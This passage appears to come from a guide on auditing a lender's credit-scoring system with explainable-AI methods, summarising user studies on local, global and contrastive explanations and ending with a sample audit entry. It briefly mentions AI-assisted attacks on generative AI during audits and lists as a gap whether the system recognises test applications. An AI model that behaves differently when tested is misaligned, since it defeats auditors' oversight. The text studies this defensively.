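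Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that give a lender reason to reverse its decision by its own standards:

- Other models that are just as well supported by the data disagree about the applicant.
- The lender used incorrect information about her, and the correct information would lead to a different decision.
- The lender overlooked a fact about her that would change the decision.

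A counterfactual can help with the second kind by showing whether an error in Alice's debt record made a difference. But these standards are the lender's own, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to them. If Alice's complaint is that the lender shouldn't use postcodes at all, she doesn't need to show that she would have repaid the loan, only that her postcode made the difference. An auditor can test this without relying on any explanation from the lender.

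## Reporting to the people who must use the explanation

An auditor who has established that the lender refused Alice because of her postcode still has to explain the result to people who ran none of the tests, such as a regulator, the lender's board or Alice herself. They can draw the wrong conclusion even from a true explanation. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to explanations of AI systems, but *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that results on different measures often disagree.

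Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, separate satisfaction, trust, understanding and performance, and warn that an explanation can persuade people without improving their understanding. For an audit, it helps to distinguish five outcomes:

| Outcome | What it would mean at the lender |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Readers find the explanation clear and complete |
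| Trust | Readers are willing to accept the lender's decisions |
| Prediction of the system | Readers can tell how the lender would treat a new applicant |
| Detection of faults | Readers notice that postcodes affect decisions |
| Better decisions | Loan officers make better decisions, with or without the system |

An audit report mainly has to help readers predict the system's behavior and notice its faults. Satisfaction and trust are easier to measure, so many experiments measure only those.

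### What people learn from a contrast

Miller argued that people naturally ask contrastive questions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn more from contrastive answers. The 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people, such as a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates for her. A one-sided explanation listed every reason why pilates suited her. A contrastive one named the exercise most people would choose, resistance training, and explained that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a model trained on other people's unaided answers.

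Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with help and five more alone. These are the shares of correct answers, adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| Help | With help | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 57% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted popular choice | 56% | 47% |

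The gap between 47% and 39% is fairly small (0.35 standard deviations) but statistically significant. The choice of foil may also matter, although the difference between the predicted foil and the random one was only marginally significant.

People's ability to choose exercises improved, but the experiment didn't test whether they understood the AI. The AI was wrong in four of the 14 tasks, and people followed its bad advice 58% of the time with either kind of explanation, so the contrast didn't protect them from its mistakes. The foil was also wrong in those four tasks, which meant the contrastive explanation compared two poor choices.

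### Why people prefer different explanations

People don't always prefer contrastive explanations. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked 698 people to imagine one of six situations, such as a loan refusal or a medical diagnosis, and to rank six explanations of the AI's decision. The "complete" explanation listed every factor. Three contrasted the person with a hypothetical version of themselves, someone who got the opposite result, or their own past. The last two described a similar person who got the same result, one briefly and one in full.

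Overall, the complete explanation ranked first for trust, usefulness and understanding. But for the loan refusal, people preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with an approved customer. This is understandable, because someone who has just been refused a loan wants to know how to get one. For a driving app that predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation.

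Preferences also differed between people in the same situation. Some disliked any comparison, some disliked only comparisons with others, and some liked reading about people similar to themselves. Better-educated participants found the complete explanation easier to understand.

In written comments, 135 people judged explanations by whether they mentioned features that seemed important or unnecessary. Many thought income should matter for a loan, and some objected to any mention of gender, age or marriage. An auditor shouldn't follow this preference, because an explanation that left out a discriminatory feature might please readers more than one that revealed it. The participants only ranked explanations of invented decisions, so the results can't show which explanation they understood best.

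### Local and global explanations of unfairness

An older experiment came closer to an auditor's task. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 crowd workers predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- how strongly each feature counts in general (global, non-contrastive)
- how often past defendants in each category, such as an age group, had the predicted outcome (global, non-contrastive)
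- which changes to this defendant would reverse the prediction (local, contrastive)
- how many similar past defendants had the predicted outcome (local, non-contrastive)

Participants rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. In two of them, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated those two as less fair, and the local explanations increased the difference. The contrastive explanation stated that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction, which readers of the global explanations had to infer.

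The contrastive explanation raised this concern only among people who already thought it unfair to use race, and about a third of the participants did not think it unfair. Global explanations instead made people who already trusted machine learning rate its predictions as even fairer.

These results favour local explanations less than they seem to, because the researchers chose which cases to show. Only 23 of about 1,000 test cases depended on race in this way. Someone shown six random cases would have had about a 13% chance of seeing at least one. A local example can make a fault obvious once an auditor has found it, but readers also need to know how she chose the example and how common such cases are.

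*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that global explanations help people judge predictions based on data, such as the risk of reoffending, but only give them more work when they can check a prediction by reading a text. Loan decisions are more like the first case, since nobody can check Alice's score by reading her application.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing a global contrastive explanation. In the experiment, 48 non-experts made parole decisions without the AI, with its recommendations, and with its recommendations plus a chart of its ethnic bias. Their decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias with the chart than without the AI, but were only marginally fairer than with the recommendations alone. The bias figures in the charts came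 from a random number generator. The experiment suggests that a warning about bias can change people's decisions, but not that an accurate description of a bias helps them find it.

### Satisfaction and trust after a mistake

In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 students played patients over six simulated weeks. An AI first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, then changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease in week five. One group saw a chart each week with the probability of each disease and a reason for the AI's decision (local). Another group read a tutorial at the start, which explained that the AI tries the most likely diagnosis first and can be wrong (global). A third group got no explanation.

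The local explanations largely prevented satisfaction from falling when the first diagnosis failed, although the effect was small. The global explanation, a tutorial, made no difference to the weekly ratings. At the end, both groups that received explanations were more likely than the group that received none to say they understood why the AI had changed its diagnosis. Alam and Mueller conclude that the global explanation was better for understanding, but they found no significant difference between global and local explanations in pairwise tests.

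Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, had 449 crowd workers run an imaginary lemonade stand for small amounts of real money. Everyone got advice of the same quality, and only its label varied. After several days of perfect advice, participants got advice to make ten cups on a day when nobody bought any. The share who followed the advice then fell by 41% among those who had seen no explanation of the algorithm, by 16% among those whose label mentioned past sales and market demand, and by 21% among those whose label claimed "90 percent certainty".

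The researchers treat the label about sales and demand as similar to a local explanation, but its wording was the same every day. The label contained no information about the failure, yet it made people more forgiving. Auditors should be wary of this effect, which a company might want.

More recent experiments also find that explanations can raise trust, but give little support to the idea that local explanations satisfy people while global ones teach them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 on five-point scales, with no difference between local and global charts. The experiment did not test whether participants actually understood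 more. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants who saw both kinds of explanation were about equally likely to base their trust on either.

### When better understanding lowers trust

If a system is unfair, people who understand it should trust it less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used five tools, including SHAP, LIME and anchors, to explain biased models to 818 non-experts. The better people understood a model, the more bias they noticed and the less they trusted it.

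The researchers raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations when they made the model fairer, and by 0.19 when they redesigned the chart so that people noticed less bias in the same model. Alice's lender could therefore gain trust by dropping postcodes or by drawing a less revealing chart, and a regulator couldn't tell which it had done from a survey of customers' trust.

An explanation can also improve decisions without helping people predict the system. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some saw feature importance scores, some a single counterfactual, and some a counterfactual with a range of values. For Alice, a single counterfactual might be "a debt of 10,000 euros" and a range "any debt up to 10,000 euros".

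People who saw ranges estimated prices more accurately than people with no explanation, and relied on the AI more often. But none of the explanations made people better at predicting the AI's output for a new house. Röber and colleagues call ranges superior, although the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. In their statistical model, error fell by 0.164 with ranges, 0.123 with single counterfactuals and 0.097 with importance scores.

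Anchors did better in the small student experiment described earlier, perhaps because readers can see which other cases a rule covers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people were worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none.

### How far this applies to auditors

Most of these participants were students or crowd workers who spent less than half an hour on a task. An auditor can spend weeks on a system, choose her own cases and repeat a test if she doubts the result. Truss and colleagues found the largest gains among people with the least experience of such explanations, so the benefits are probably smaller for auditors. The experiments are a better guide to readers of audit reports, because many of them have never seen a SHAP chart.

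In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) suggest that auditors and compliance officers typically have a medium level of both technical knowledge and knowledge of the field, such as lending. They recommend counterfactuals, attributions and surrogates for this group, but they did not test the recommendation. There is little evidence from professionals, but explanations also worked poorly for the legal experts and Portuguese job counsellors described earlier.

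*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 people auditing generative AI, but it compared work with and without AI assistants, not different kinds of explanation. The assistants raised the success rate of attacks on the system from 4.0% to 14.2%. They also helped individual auditors try a wider range of attacks, but their suggestions could narrow what people explored next. An explanation could plausibly narrow exploration too. An auditor who reads that debt was the main reason Alice was refused may use the remaining queries to investigate debt.

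In *WeAudit* (2025), members of the public audited image generators, and one participant said that comparing the images made it easier to judge the systems critically. An auditor can likewise print Alice's two test applications side by side.

### What to state about each explanation

An auditor should first state the scope of her explanation and the population it covers. "Postcodes caused a quarter of refusals" means little unless readers know whose refusals she examined and over what period. If she explains a single case, she should say why she chose it and how many others are like it.

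The auditor should next state the foil, or the baseline if the explanation is a feature attribution. She should also state which version of the system she examined, when she examined it, and whether she could submit her own applications. If the lender supplied an explanation or selected the records, she should say so and state which parts she checked.

The evidence needed to show fidelity depends on the method. For a direct test of the system, the inputs and outputs are enough, while for a surrogate the auditor should report how often it agrees with the system for each group of applicants. For attributions, *Who is Responsible?* (2025) proposes changing the features that the explanation emphasises and comparing the effect with that of changing the same number of random features. If changing the emphasised features does not affect the output more, the explanation probably does not identify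 the features that matter. The auditor should also repeat the method with slightly different inputs and new random samples, and report how much the explanation changes. If the system is a language model, she should keep the prompts, any retrieved documents, records of tool use and the settings that control randomness.

Fidelity doesn't guarantee that people can use an explanation. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) asked people to look for bias in models that detect hate speech, and it points to a possible mismatch between how people interpret explanations and how automatic tests score them.

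The last item is what the auditor could not establish. Suppose the lender received 1,000 applications in 2025, of which 300 came from listed postcodes. An entry could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did the lender refuse applicants in listed postcodes rather than approve them? |
| Finding | It refused 120 of the 300. When we changed only the postcode, it approved 30 of those 120 (25%) and still refused the other 90. |
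| Scope and population | Global: all applications from listed postcodes in 2025 |
| Foil | Approval of the same application at an unlisted postcode |
| Example | Alice scored 1.5 and needed 3. With an unlisted postcode she scored 3.5. At her own address, a debt of 10,000 euros or less would also have been enough. We chose her case because she complained. |
| Access | Test applications to version 4 of the system, 2–6 March 2026. The lender supplied the 2025 records. We did not see the code. |
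| Fidelity | Direct test, with no surrogate. All 120 original applications received the recorded decision again. |
| Known gaps | Why the lender listed these postcodes; people who never applied; whether living there lowers incomes; whether the system recognises test applications |

Before publishing, the auditor could show this entry to a few people who know nothing about the lender and ask them whether the lender would approve someone in a listed postcode who earns 40,000 euros and owes 10,000. The correct answer is yes, because these are Bob's details. If any readers say no, they may think that the lender refuses everyone in those postcodes, and the auditor should rewrite the entry.
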